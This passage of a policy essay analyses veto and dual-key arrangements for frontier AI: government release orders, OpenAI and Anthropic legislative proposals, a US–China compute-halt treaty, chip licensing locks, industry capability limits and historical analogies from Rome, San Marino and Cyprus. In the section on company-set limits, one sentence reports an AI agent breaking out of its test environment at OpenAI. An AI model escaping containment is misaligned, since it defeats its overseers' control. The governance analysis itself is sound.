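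The official's denial has a practical effect. If the government never formally grants permission, it also never formally refuses it, so it need not give reasons and a company has no decision to appeal.

The two cases also suggest that a developer might gain by not asking first. OpenAI asked, which delayed its public release by 13 days. Anthropic released without asking, and its release was then offline for 19 days. A developer that expected the same delays and cared only about days on the market would do better to release first if it put the chance of a shutdown below 13/19, or 68%. A real company would be more cautious, because a sudden withdrawal breaks its customers' products and damages its relations with the government. Even so, an occasional veto after release may not persuade developers to ask beforehand.

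### The framework nobody can read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the 1 August deadline, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

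The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government gave it 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. In early November officials declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), despite a September agreement with the group. The framework was still unpublished at the start of December.

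Outsiders therefore cannot tell what happens by default if the government has not replied after 30 days. The framework may let the developer proceed, expect it to keep waiting, or make different arrangements for different companies.

Some of the secrecy is justified. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worried the government most. But officials could publish the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and the appeal procedure without revealing the tests.

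### Law and favouritism

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the voluntary programme a de facto licensing system in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed. Transformer wrote that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the Fable order "arbitrary" because it followed no agreed test or threshold.

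The government's legal authority is also doubtful. According to Just Security, a mandatory permit would need either an existing law, which the June order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The Fable order used export-control law instead. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls those rules "a strained fit", partly because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to a model's future outputs does not count as a release. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a rule from the previous administration that would have created an export category for model weights.

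A court could settle the question if somebody brought a case. But a company that wants its model back within weeks has a strong reason to negotiate instead, so a legally weak order can still work.

The accusation of favouritism rests on the government's history with Anthropic. The Pentagon had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which makes it harder to tell whether officials acted against Fable because of the model or because of its maker. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It is more concerned that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. It does not claim that either has happened.

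OpenAI's experience weakens the simplest version of the charge of favouritism, because the government also delayed a company with which it had better relations, and cited similar dangers. But it sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it sent Anthropic a binding order after its launch. Whether that difference reflects favouritism depends partly on what officials told Anthropic before 9 June, and the only public account of that comes from an unnamed official.

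The free-market James Madison Institute had warned in May that later administrations would use any such "choke point" as a tool of political power. It preferred voluntary testing a few weeks before release. Events in June exposed a difficulty with that position, since a government can use its other powers to make a voluntary programme compulsory without changing the programme's terms.

### What the two companies proposed

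OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for a federal law shortly before these disputes, OpenAI on 2 June and Anthropic on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

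The proposal is weaker than a veto rule, because a developer could lawfully release a model over the government's objection, whereas Bibulus had the law on his side when he objected. It would still put some pressure on developers. Anyone harmed by a model could point out in court that its maker had ignored a published warning, and OpenAI says the law should give companies no blanket protection from liability. The proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not passed a recognised evaluation, so a company that wanted government customers would have a reason to wait for one even after the deadline.

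In a commentary on the plan, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology accepts that publicity and liability may be enough for most risks, but argues that they are not enough for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe (Khan, 2026). She also criticises the deadline, since the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could finish 10 evaluations in time and developers submitted 15 models, five could be released untested. A developer that feared a bad result could deliberately submit its model during a rush.

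OpenAI has a fair reason to want a deadline, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up every release just by being slow. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The extension seems the better compromise, as long as the law limits how many are allowed.

Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish their test results and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The framework then offers lawmakers a set of options for letting an agency act if any of these things happened:

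- The developer failed to complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This is a veto rule, because a release goes ahead unless the agency objects. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs. But a new drug needs approval before anyone can sell it, which is a dual-key rule that the framework does not include.

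The veto would often come after release. A developer would publish its safety report on a new model when it released the model, and its general risk reports could be six months apart. The framework does not require the developer to give the agency a fixed period of notice. However, a ban on further models could apply before their release. If the agency also had to confirm that the developer had corrected the problem, the developer could not release its next model until the agency did so, and the veto rule would become a dual-key rule for that company.

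Anthropic also lists ways to stop an agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, or it might be able to impose a restriction at once in an emergency, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Either way, a court could settle the dispute, and Rome had no such arbiter in 59 BC. Another option would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

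Under that last limit, the government probably could not have withdrawn Fable on the basis of the Amazon report alone. If Anthropic is right about the flaws, the limit would have prevented a false rejection. But it would also stop the government from acting on classified intelligence that the evaluator had not seen, and such intelligence is one of the main things a government can add. Giving the government a short emergency power to act on its own evidence, with a court deciding soon afterwards, would address both problems better.

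The table compares the two proposals with the June order and with what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6:

| | If the government objects | If it does not respond | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order, as written | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead | Not covered |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic withdraws it | It stays available | Foreign employees lose access |
| GPT-5.6 | Public release waits | Public release probably waits | Not covered |
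| OpenAI's proposal | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead after the deadline | Periodic outside assessments |
| Anthropic's proposal | Agency or court can stop or reverse it | Release goes ahead | Risk reports, and perhaps restrictions |

None of these arrangements gives the government a say over whether a training run starts or continues. Anthropic's proposal uses the amount of computation in training only to decide which developers it covers. It is less clear about internal deployment. Risk reports would have to discuss the dangers of models used inside the company, and a court might read "already-deployed models" to include these models, although the framework does not say so. OpenAI would have outside assessors periodically examine powerful internal deployments, but the assessors could not stop them.

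The Fable order went further inside a company than either proposal clearly would, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. This was a side effect of export-control law, which restricts access based on a user's nationality. An American employee could lawfully have kept using the model, even for the company's most dangerous research.

### Why they are not two consuls

Unlike the consuls, a developer and a government have different powers and cannot swap roles. The government can punish the developer through export controls, contracts and court cases, while the developer can at most sue, complain publicly or withhold its services.

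This matters even when both sides say they are discussing safety. Suppose officials ask a company for something unrelated to safety, such as a change in how its model answers political questions. If retaliation would cost the company ten times as much as agreeing, any chance of retaliation above 10% makes agreeing the better choice. Officials would not have to threaten the company if it remembered how somebody else had been punished.

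The government can stop a release, but the developer has an advantage because only it can build the model, and the government wants these systems for its own work. In September Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to government customers while its legal dispute with the Pentagon continued, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. A permanent refusal would deprive the government as well as the public of a tool, though this protects a developer less if a competitor offers something just as good.

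The developer also knows much more about its model than the government does. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access, staff to work beside its testers and substantial computing power for its research. This help should improve the tests, but it makes the government depend on the developer for its evidence, a weakness described in prediction 1. Khan recommends that public officials keep the final say over testing methods even when companies help to develop them.

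Roman consuls took turns holding the initiative. A government that cannot build a frontier model never gets such a turn, but it can make a counter-offer, as it did when it proposed the limited preview of GPT-5.6. In the earlier bargaining model, a reviewer who can make an offer does better than one who can only answer yes or no. OpenAI, which conceded more, was also in more of a hurry than the officials, as prediction 3 would suggest.

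The US government could force Fable's American developer to take the model offline within hours, but it had no similar power over the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws.

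## Rivals holding keys over each other's training runs

An agreement with China could reach developers whom American export controls cannot. It would also resemble the consulship more closely than any arrangement between a company and its government, because the two countries are rivals and neither can give orders to the other. The United States and China have made no agreement to stop or limit training runs, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, have drafted one. They think AI much smarter than people would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods.

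### A halt led by two rivals

In their plan, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the two countries lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. The rules would depend on how much computation a training run uses, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

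| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | The developer needs no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out the run |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the upper limit.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would track the specialised chips used in large training runs, which need thousands of them. Governments would look for existing chips through compulsory reporting, intelligence work and records of electricity use, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the owner was running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China would also gather their own evidence,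 since neither would trust the other's word.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. In their main text, Scher and colleagues do not give the council a voting rule or name anyone who could authorise a run above the limit. A majority of two members is both of them, so any exception would in practice fall under a dual-key rule unless one country could decide alone. If the council later admitted a third member and voted by majority, two members could outvote the third. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto before accepting that.

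Suppose China asked for an exception to train a large model for designing vaccines. American officials would have good reason to refuse if the same model could help China's armed forces. Or they might agree in return for an exception of their own, as prediction 4 suggests. Each such trade would weaken the halt for countries with no seat on the council.

The limit would also weaken if the council did nothing. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two thirds each year. They propose restricting research to slow this trend. If it continued anyway, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years' time would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now. Either country could then refuse to lower the limit if it was gaining from the change, as in the struggle over the default in prediction 2. A safer rule would cut the limit by two thirds every year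 unless both countries voted to keep it.

According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of the 2026 models, which makes the choice of limit more important. The proposed limit is a hundred times lower.

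Two keyholders would not be enough if other countries kept developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. The coalition would therefore use export controls and sanctions against outsiders, and its members might go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

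So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The first meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

That month Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A channel for incidents lets either government warn the other, but not stop a training run. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building,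 and the channel could be a small step of that kind.

### Licences built into the chips

A lock in the chip might physically stop a computer, which a treaty cannot do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine such locks with chip tracking and legal controls. It includes offline licensing. In a typical design, a chip works at full power only while it holds a valid licence digitally signed by the licensing authority. The licence expires after a set time or amount of computation, and the operator has to load a new one. Engineers call the system offline because the chip does not need an internet connection.

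Engineers could give two countries a key each by making the chip check for two signatures. A large training run in an American or Chinese data centre would then need current licences from both Washington and Beijing.

This would be a dual-key rule, because the chips would stop if either government did not answer. Engineers could instead build a veto, with the chips running until either government sent a signed order to stop. But an operator could defeat that veto by unplugging the network cable, much as Caesar's supporters kept Bibulus from speaking in the Forum. Under the dual-key rule, blocking messages would not keep the chips running, because their licence would still expire.

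Two-party licensing of this kind is still only a design. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use. Scher and colleagues think remote checks on chips are also at an early stage, and that owners of existing chips could avoid new restrictions by not updating the chips' built-in software. The coalition they propose would therefore begin with on-site inspectors while engineers worked on locks that are hard to tamper with.

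If one party withholds its licence in the middle of a run, the developer can save the partly trained model and resume later, so it loses time but not finished work. Suppose a run takes 90 days, each licence lasts 30, and idle chips cost the developer $2 million a day. A party that refuses to renew on day 60 and holds out for 30 days costs the developer $60 million. It could demand a concession worth almost that much, even on a matter unrelated to AI. Shorter licences would stop a dangerous run sooner but create more chances to demand concessions, because a 90-day run needs two renewals with 30-day licences and 12 with weekly ones.

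The danger is greater if the lock covers everything the chip does. In a military crisis, one country could shut down models that the other's hospitals and banks were using. A licence should therefore apply only to large training runs, but the chip or an inspector would have to reliably distinguish training from ordinary use. Even then, each government would have reason to hide some unlocked chips in case its rival abused the key. Widespread hoarding would make the locks useless, so two-party licensing would still need chip tracking.

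### Limits the companies would set themselves

Companies have begun to discuss a limit based on what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 2.08. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

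Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each company show it has sufficient safeguards before passing a limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

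Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too dismissive of a first proposal, but nobody can enforce a limit without a number and someone to check it. Altman and Brockman had a practical argument for shared rules. After an AI agent broke out of its test environment at OpenAI in September, the company paused work on its strongest models, and they said the pause had come at "a real competitive cost". A company has less to lose by pausing if it expects its rivals to pause too.

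Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure.

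OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time through later stages of training. Mowshowitz also notes that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare across companies.

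Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much such a limit might slow progress. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At 52%, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Companies would also probably put more effort into the stages the limit did not cover.

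Under these proposals, no company would hold a key to another's training run. Kaplan describes a plan in which each company would adopt the limits individually, so each would still decide whether it had kept its own promise. An accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September has a similar weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by each company's board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

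### A lawsuit over slowing down

American competition law gives companies a reason to avoid vetoes over each other. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California and asked to represent other paying customers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

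The subscribers say the coordination mostly took place on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day. The lawsuit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees had asked the government to support a global effort.

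The subscribers object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement. A written contract that let Anthropic veto OpenAI's training runs would be much stronger evidence. The companies could argue that safety justified it, but few would want to test that argument in court. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate safety talks "or at least enable" them. A law creating the vetoes would be safer for the companies than a private contract, and it could also protect customers.

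### Two developers taking turns

Customers would have good reason to want those protections. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, take turns proposing training runs above a certain size. Alder may propose one run in each of the first and third quarters, and Birch may propose one in each of the second and fourth. Either may veto the other's run without giving a reason. Each run earns its developer 10 units and costs the other 6 in lost business.

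If the two rivals thought only about the current quarter, each would veto every run the other proposed to avoid losing 6, and after a year both would have gained nothing. If they approved everything, each would earn 20 from its own two runs and lose 12 from its rival's, for a gain of 8. They therefore have a strong reason to trade approvals.

Suppose Alder and Birch both know that a single veto would end the trade for good. When Alder proposes a run, Birch weighs a loss of 6 now against a gain of 10 next quarter. If Birch values a unit next quarter at d times a unit today, it approves whenever 10 × d is at least 6, or d is at least 0.6. Most established companies are much more patient than that.

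The calculation leaves out harm to other people. If each run caused 20 units of expected harm to the public, Alder and Birch would still approve it, because together they would gain 4.

The trade would break down when a rival's run threatened too much of Birch's business. With d at 0.9, Birch would accept a loss of up to 9 to protect a future gain of 10. It would veto a run that cost it 12, even if the run was safe. Birch would therefore block its competitor's biggest advances. Some of those might also be the most dangerous runs, in which case a veto meant to protect Birch's business would also protect the public.

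A weaker company would veto more often. If Birch's own runs earned it only 5, it would have no reason to accept a loss of 6 each time Alder took a turn. Alder would foresee this and refuse to join, so the arrangement works only between companies of similar strength.

The calendar would create other problems. If Birch had to object before the end of the quarter, Alder could propose its run on 31 March and leave Birch only a few hours to study it. Alder would also ask for the largest run it might need, because its next turn would be months away. It could split a run into two parts, each just below the size that required a proposal. The agreement would need a minimum notice period, an expiry date for unused approvals and a rule that counted connected runs together.

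A fixed end date could undo the trade. If the agreement ended on 31 December, Alder could veto Birch's fourth-quarter run without losing any later favour. Birch would expect that veto, so it would have no reason to approve Alder's third-quarter run. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to January. Real companies might cooperate for longer than this, but they would probably cooperate less as the end approached, in line with prediction 3. They could reduce the problem by renewing the agreement well before it ended.

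### Reasons and deadlines

Now suppose that a company must publish safety grounds for a veto, and that an outside panel detects and overturns 70% of false objections. If Birch considers only the current quarter, it loses 6 units by approving Alder's run and an average of 4.2 (0.7 × 6) by inventing a safety problem, because the veto still stands 30% of the time. Having to give reasons would therefore not deter Birch by itself. A penalty of more than about 2.6 units for each false objection the panel detects would make approval the better choice.

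The penalty would also discourage some honest objections, because Birch might have a well-founded suspicion about Alder's run but not enough evidence to convince the panel. A fair rule would punish only objections that Birch knew to be false, even though that knowledge is harder to prove.

If only vetoes required reasons, companies could trade approvals more easily, since a company could let a dangerous run pass without explaining why. Companies should therefore have to publish their reasons for approvals too. But Birch would have to learn a good deal about Alder's plans to write those reasons. Pachocki admitted that even publishing perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The panel could study the confidential details and give Birch only a summary of the risks, although Birch would then depend on the panel's judgement.

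A deadline would reduce the commercial value of a veto. If the 6 units of lost business were spread evenly over a year, a veto that expired after 60 days would save Birch about 1 unit. The veto could still do serious damage if Birch timed it to delay an important product. A fixed deadline would also let a dangerous run go ahead two months late, so it would be better for the veto to expire after 60 days unless the panel found a serious risk, with one short extension if the panel had not finished.

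No court can make the United States or China accept such a panel's decision. Engineers could enforce it by designing both countries' chips to start a training run only when any two of the American government, the Chinese government and the panel have signed. If one government refused without good reason, the other could still start the run with the panel's signature. But each government would have to accept that it could be outvoted even when it thought the run dangerous.

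## How keyholders are chosen and held to account

Whoever appointed the members of a panel that could outvote Washington or Beijing would influence how they voted. This problem is also the main objection to using the consuls as a model for AI. Voters elected both consuls, who were often rivals, and each was personally accountable for his actions. Most AI keyholders are appointed, and many work for the company they are supposed to restrain. If the way consuls gained and left office made them willing to oppose each other, a company that copied only their veto would benefit from it much less than Rome did.

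### Why a consul could refuse his colleague

The assembly that elected the consuls voted in 193 groups, and a candidate needed a majority of them. He did not need his future colleague's approval, and his colleague could not dismiss him afterwards. His term ended after a year whatever he did, so he could not keep his job by being agreeable.

The consulship brought more prestige than any other office. Romans dated each year by the names of its two consuls, and Beck and colleagues describe the consuls' military deeds as central to how Rome told its own history. Competition for honour gave each consul a reason to watch the other, but it could also make him reckless. In December 218 BC the consul Tiberius Sempronius Longus attacked Hannibal at the river Trebia while his colleague, Publius Scipio, was recovering from a wound. According to Polybius, Sempronius wanted a victory before Scipio recovered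 and before the next consuls took office. He lost much of the army. Polybius was close to Scipio's family, so he may have been unfair to Sempronius, but the motive is believable in a consul with a few months left in office.

After his year in office, a consul returned to the Senate and could face trial. Romans rarely tried sitting consuls, but from 149 BC they set up permanent courts in which a citizen could prosecute former consuls.

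Both consuls of 63 BC were later held to account for what they had done. A court convicted Gaius Antonius in 59 BC, and he went into exile. Cicero had executed five conspirators without a trial after the Senate advised it. In 58 BC Clodius passed a law against anyone who had executed citizens without a trial, and Cicero fled. The Senate's advice did not protect him. Politics mattered at least as much as justice in both cases, so a consul could not be sure that governing well would keep him safe.

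### How consuls avoided a reckoning

The two consuls had more in common with each other than with most Romans. A law of 342 BC reportedly required one of them to be a plebeian, but by then leading plebeian families were joining the patricians in a single aristocracy. The richest citizens also controlled nearly half of the 193 voting groups. Two consuls might compete fiercely for a command and still agree about debt or land. Similarly, one keyholder from a company's research staff and one from its legal department could agree too readily if both own shares in the company.

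Rivals could also make deals. Cicero gave Antonius the rich province of Macedonia, which had fallen to Cicero by lot, to keep him from helping the conspirators. That trade arguably served the public, but a pact of 54 BC, which Cicero describes in a letter to his friend Atticus, did not. The two consuls agreed to help two candidates win the next election. In return, the candidates promised to produce three augurs and two former consuls who would lie about formalities the consuls needed for their provincial commands, or else pay a large sum. The pact became public only because one of the candidates, Gaius Memmius, read it out in the Senate.

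A consul could put off a trial by moving straight into a military command, because a man away on public business was generally safe from prosecution. The Senate extended consuls' commands beyond their year in office to keep experienced generals in the field. According to Beck and colleagues, it first did this in 327 BC and made about eight such extensions a year during the war with Hannibal.

Caesar benefited most from this protection. A tribune tried to bring him to trial soon after his consulship, but Caesar appealed to the other tribunes and escaped because he was absent on public service. His command in Gaul, originally for five years, lasted until he invaded Italy in January 49 BC, nine years after his consulship, and he had still not been tried for his conduct as consul. He had wanted to go directly from that command to a second consulship, and Suetonius reports that Cato had repeatedly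 sworn to prosecute him as soon as he gave up his army. Morstein-Marx doubts that fear of a trial was Caesar's main motive for war.

Delay weakens the threat of punishment even if the trial eventually happens. In the earlier example, a chance of punishment above 20% was enough to deter a consul from ignoring a veto. Suppose the punishment matters 10% less to him with each year of delay. The chance of punishment must then be above 22% to deter him if the trial is one year away, and above 57% if it is ten years away.

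### Six months in San Marino

San Marino, a small republic surrounded by Italy, still has two heads of state who can veto each other. They are now called Captains Regent, but the Reggenza della Repubblica's *The Captains Regent* traces the office to a document of 12 December 1243, which calls its two holders consuls, a title medieval Italian towns had borrowed from Rome. Under the Republic of San Marino's *Qualified Law on the Captains Regent* (2005), the parliament elects them by secret ballot for six months. They may hold no other post and practise no profession during that time, and afterwards they cannot return to office for three years.

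Either of San Marino's two captains can block any measure the other takes, but must give reasons, according to the Government of San Marino's *I Capitani Reggenti*. Nobody can punish a captain during the six-month term. After it ends, any registered voter has 15 days to complain to the constitutional court about what the captains did or failed to do.

The Republic of San Marino's *Legge Qualificata 25 aprile 2003 n.55* (2003) gives the court five days to decide whether to admit a complaint, then allows 20 days for written arguments and at most another 20 before the hearing. A captain could therefore be in court only about two months after leaving office. The court considers only how the captains carried out their public duties, and leaves crimes and claims for damages to the ordinary courts. A complainant who acts recklessly may also face proceedings in an ordinary court.

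This procedure dates from 1499. Until 2003 the parliament appointed two of its own members as the judges, so politicians were judging politicians. The constitutional court is more independent. Its members need the votes of two thirds of the parliament and may be foreigners. They may not run a business, stand for election or take part in a political party or trade union.

San Marino has thus kept short terms and accountability after office but lost most of the rivalry between its two captains. Members of parliament vote for a pair of candidates, usually from the parties in the governing coalition. The office has also lost most of its power. The captains preside over parliament without a vote. They can send a law back once but must sign it if parliament passes it again. When the captains governed more directly, one was always a noble, and he held most of the power in practice.

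The office's long life is therefore weak evidence that two keyholders will stop each other's mistakes, but better evidence that a state can routinely review its leaders' conduct without waiting for a scandal or a change of government. An AI company could do the same by having an outsider review each keyholder's decisions at the end of a fixed term. Fifteen days would be too little time for complaints, though, because a model's faults may take months to appear.

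### Two communities in Cyprus

Cyprus, by contrast, had plenty of rivalry. It became independent from Britain in August 1960, with a Greek Cypriot majority and a Turkish Cypriot minority. Under the *Constitution of Cyprus* (1960), voters chose a president and a vice-president on the same day but separately. Greek Cypriots elected the president and Turkish Cypriots the vice-president, each for five years, according to the Government of Cyprus' *Cyprus at a Glance*.

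The president and vice-president of Cyprus each had a final veto over decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. The one exception in foreign affairs, quoted in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, was that neither could keep Cyprus out of an organisation or alliance to which both Greece and Turkey belonged. The president chose seven ministers and the vice-president three. The vice-president could suggest subjects for the ministers to discuss, but neither leader could vote at their meetings, so the vice-president relied heavily on his veto.

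The first president was Archbishop Makarios, and the first vice-president was Fazıl Küçük. Their government broke down in a little over three years:

| Date | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 1961 | Greek Cypriot ministers want mixed army units, while Küçük wants separate ones | Küçük vetoes the plan, and the planned army never forms |
| December 1961 | Turkish Cypriot members of parliament oppose an income tax bill | The bill fails, because taxes need a majority of each community's members |
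| December 1962 | A temporary law on separate Greek and Turkish town councils expires | Each side brings in its own replacement |
| 25 April 1963 | The constitutional court considers the two replacements | It rules both invalid |
| 30 November 1963 | Makarios proposes 13 amendments, including an end to both vetoes | Turkey rejects them |
| 21 December 1963 | Fighting begins in Nicosia, the capital | Turkish Cypriots cease to take part in the government |

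Only the first of these disputes involved the leaders' personal veto, but in all of them both leaders had an incentive to refuse concessions. Each needed votes only from his own community, so he could lose support by conceding to the other side but risked nothing at the next election by refusing. The Roman consuls also quarrelled, but the same voters had elected both, so a consul who ruined the year's business disappointed his own supporters as well as his colleague's.

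The breakdown had other causes besides the veto. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots wanted to divide the island, and both communities had armed groups. The minority had special protections because the Greek Cypriot majority could otherwise have outvoted it. Still, Cyprus is a reason not to assume that elected keyholders will compromise because they have to face voters, since that depends partly on whether they face the same voters.

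An American and a Chinese keyholder would be in the position of Makarios and Küçük, since each would answer only to people at home. A neutral third member, like the panel suggested for the two countries' chips, might not be enough. The Cypriot constitutional court had one judge from each community and a German president, Ernst Forsthoff. It could strike down both sides' rules for the towns but could not write new ones, so the two communities still had to agree on what would replace them. Forsthoff resigned in May 1963. A panel for the chips would need the power to approve a training run as well as to reject excuses for blocking one.

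### Can a second official stop a bribe?

Organisations often require two officials to approve a decision because they assume that two people are harder to bribe than one. Economists call this dual-key rule the four-eyes principle, and laboratory experiments only partly support it.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle on 192 people in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a "briber" could send up to 12 units of money to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units. The favour cost the official 4 units and outsiders (either other participants or a medical charity) 24. In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and the honest choice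 took effect if that didn't produce agreement.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% of the time with two, even though either of the two could stop a deal. When the two had to split the bribe, deals still succeeded 42% of the time. If each official had gone along with a deal 25% of the time and decided independently, both would have done so only about 6% of the time. Pairs were more calculating than individuals and were especially likely to return the favour for a large bribe, so bribers learned that large bribes worked. The officials' messages to each other also suggested that arguments about profit displaced concern for the people who would lose.

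Communication seems to be part of the explanation. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), 177 people, mostly students, played a simpler game in which both officials had to accept a bribe for it to work. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted about half of all bribes whether or not they could chat, but the share of bribes that both officials accepted was 25% when they could not talk and 41% when they could.

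Independent decisions would produce the lower figure (0.5 × 0.5). By the formula used earlier for shared mistakes, the higher figure implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between the two officials' choices. So half a minute of conversation removed much of the protection that the second official provided. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from a student's seminar paper and the participants received snacks instead of money.

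Horten also summarises two earlier studies. In one, conducted in China and Germany, groups of three who could talk to each other were no less corrupt than individuals. In the other, Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree to pay. These pairs, who could not communicate, paid fewer bribes than single bribers, but only when the game was repeated.

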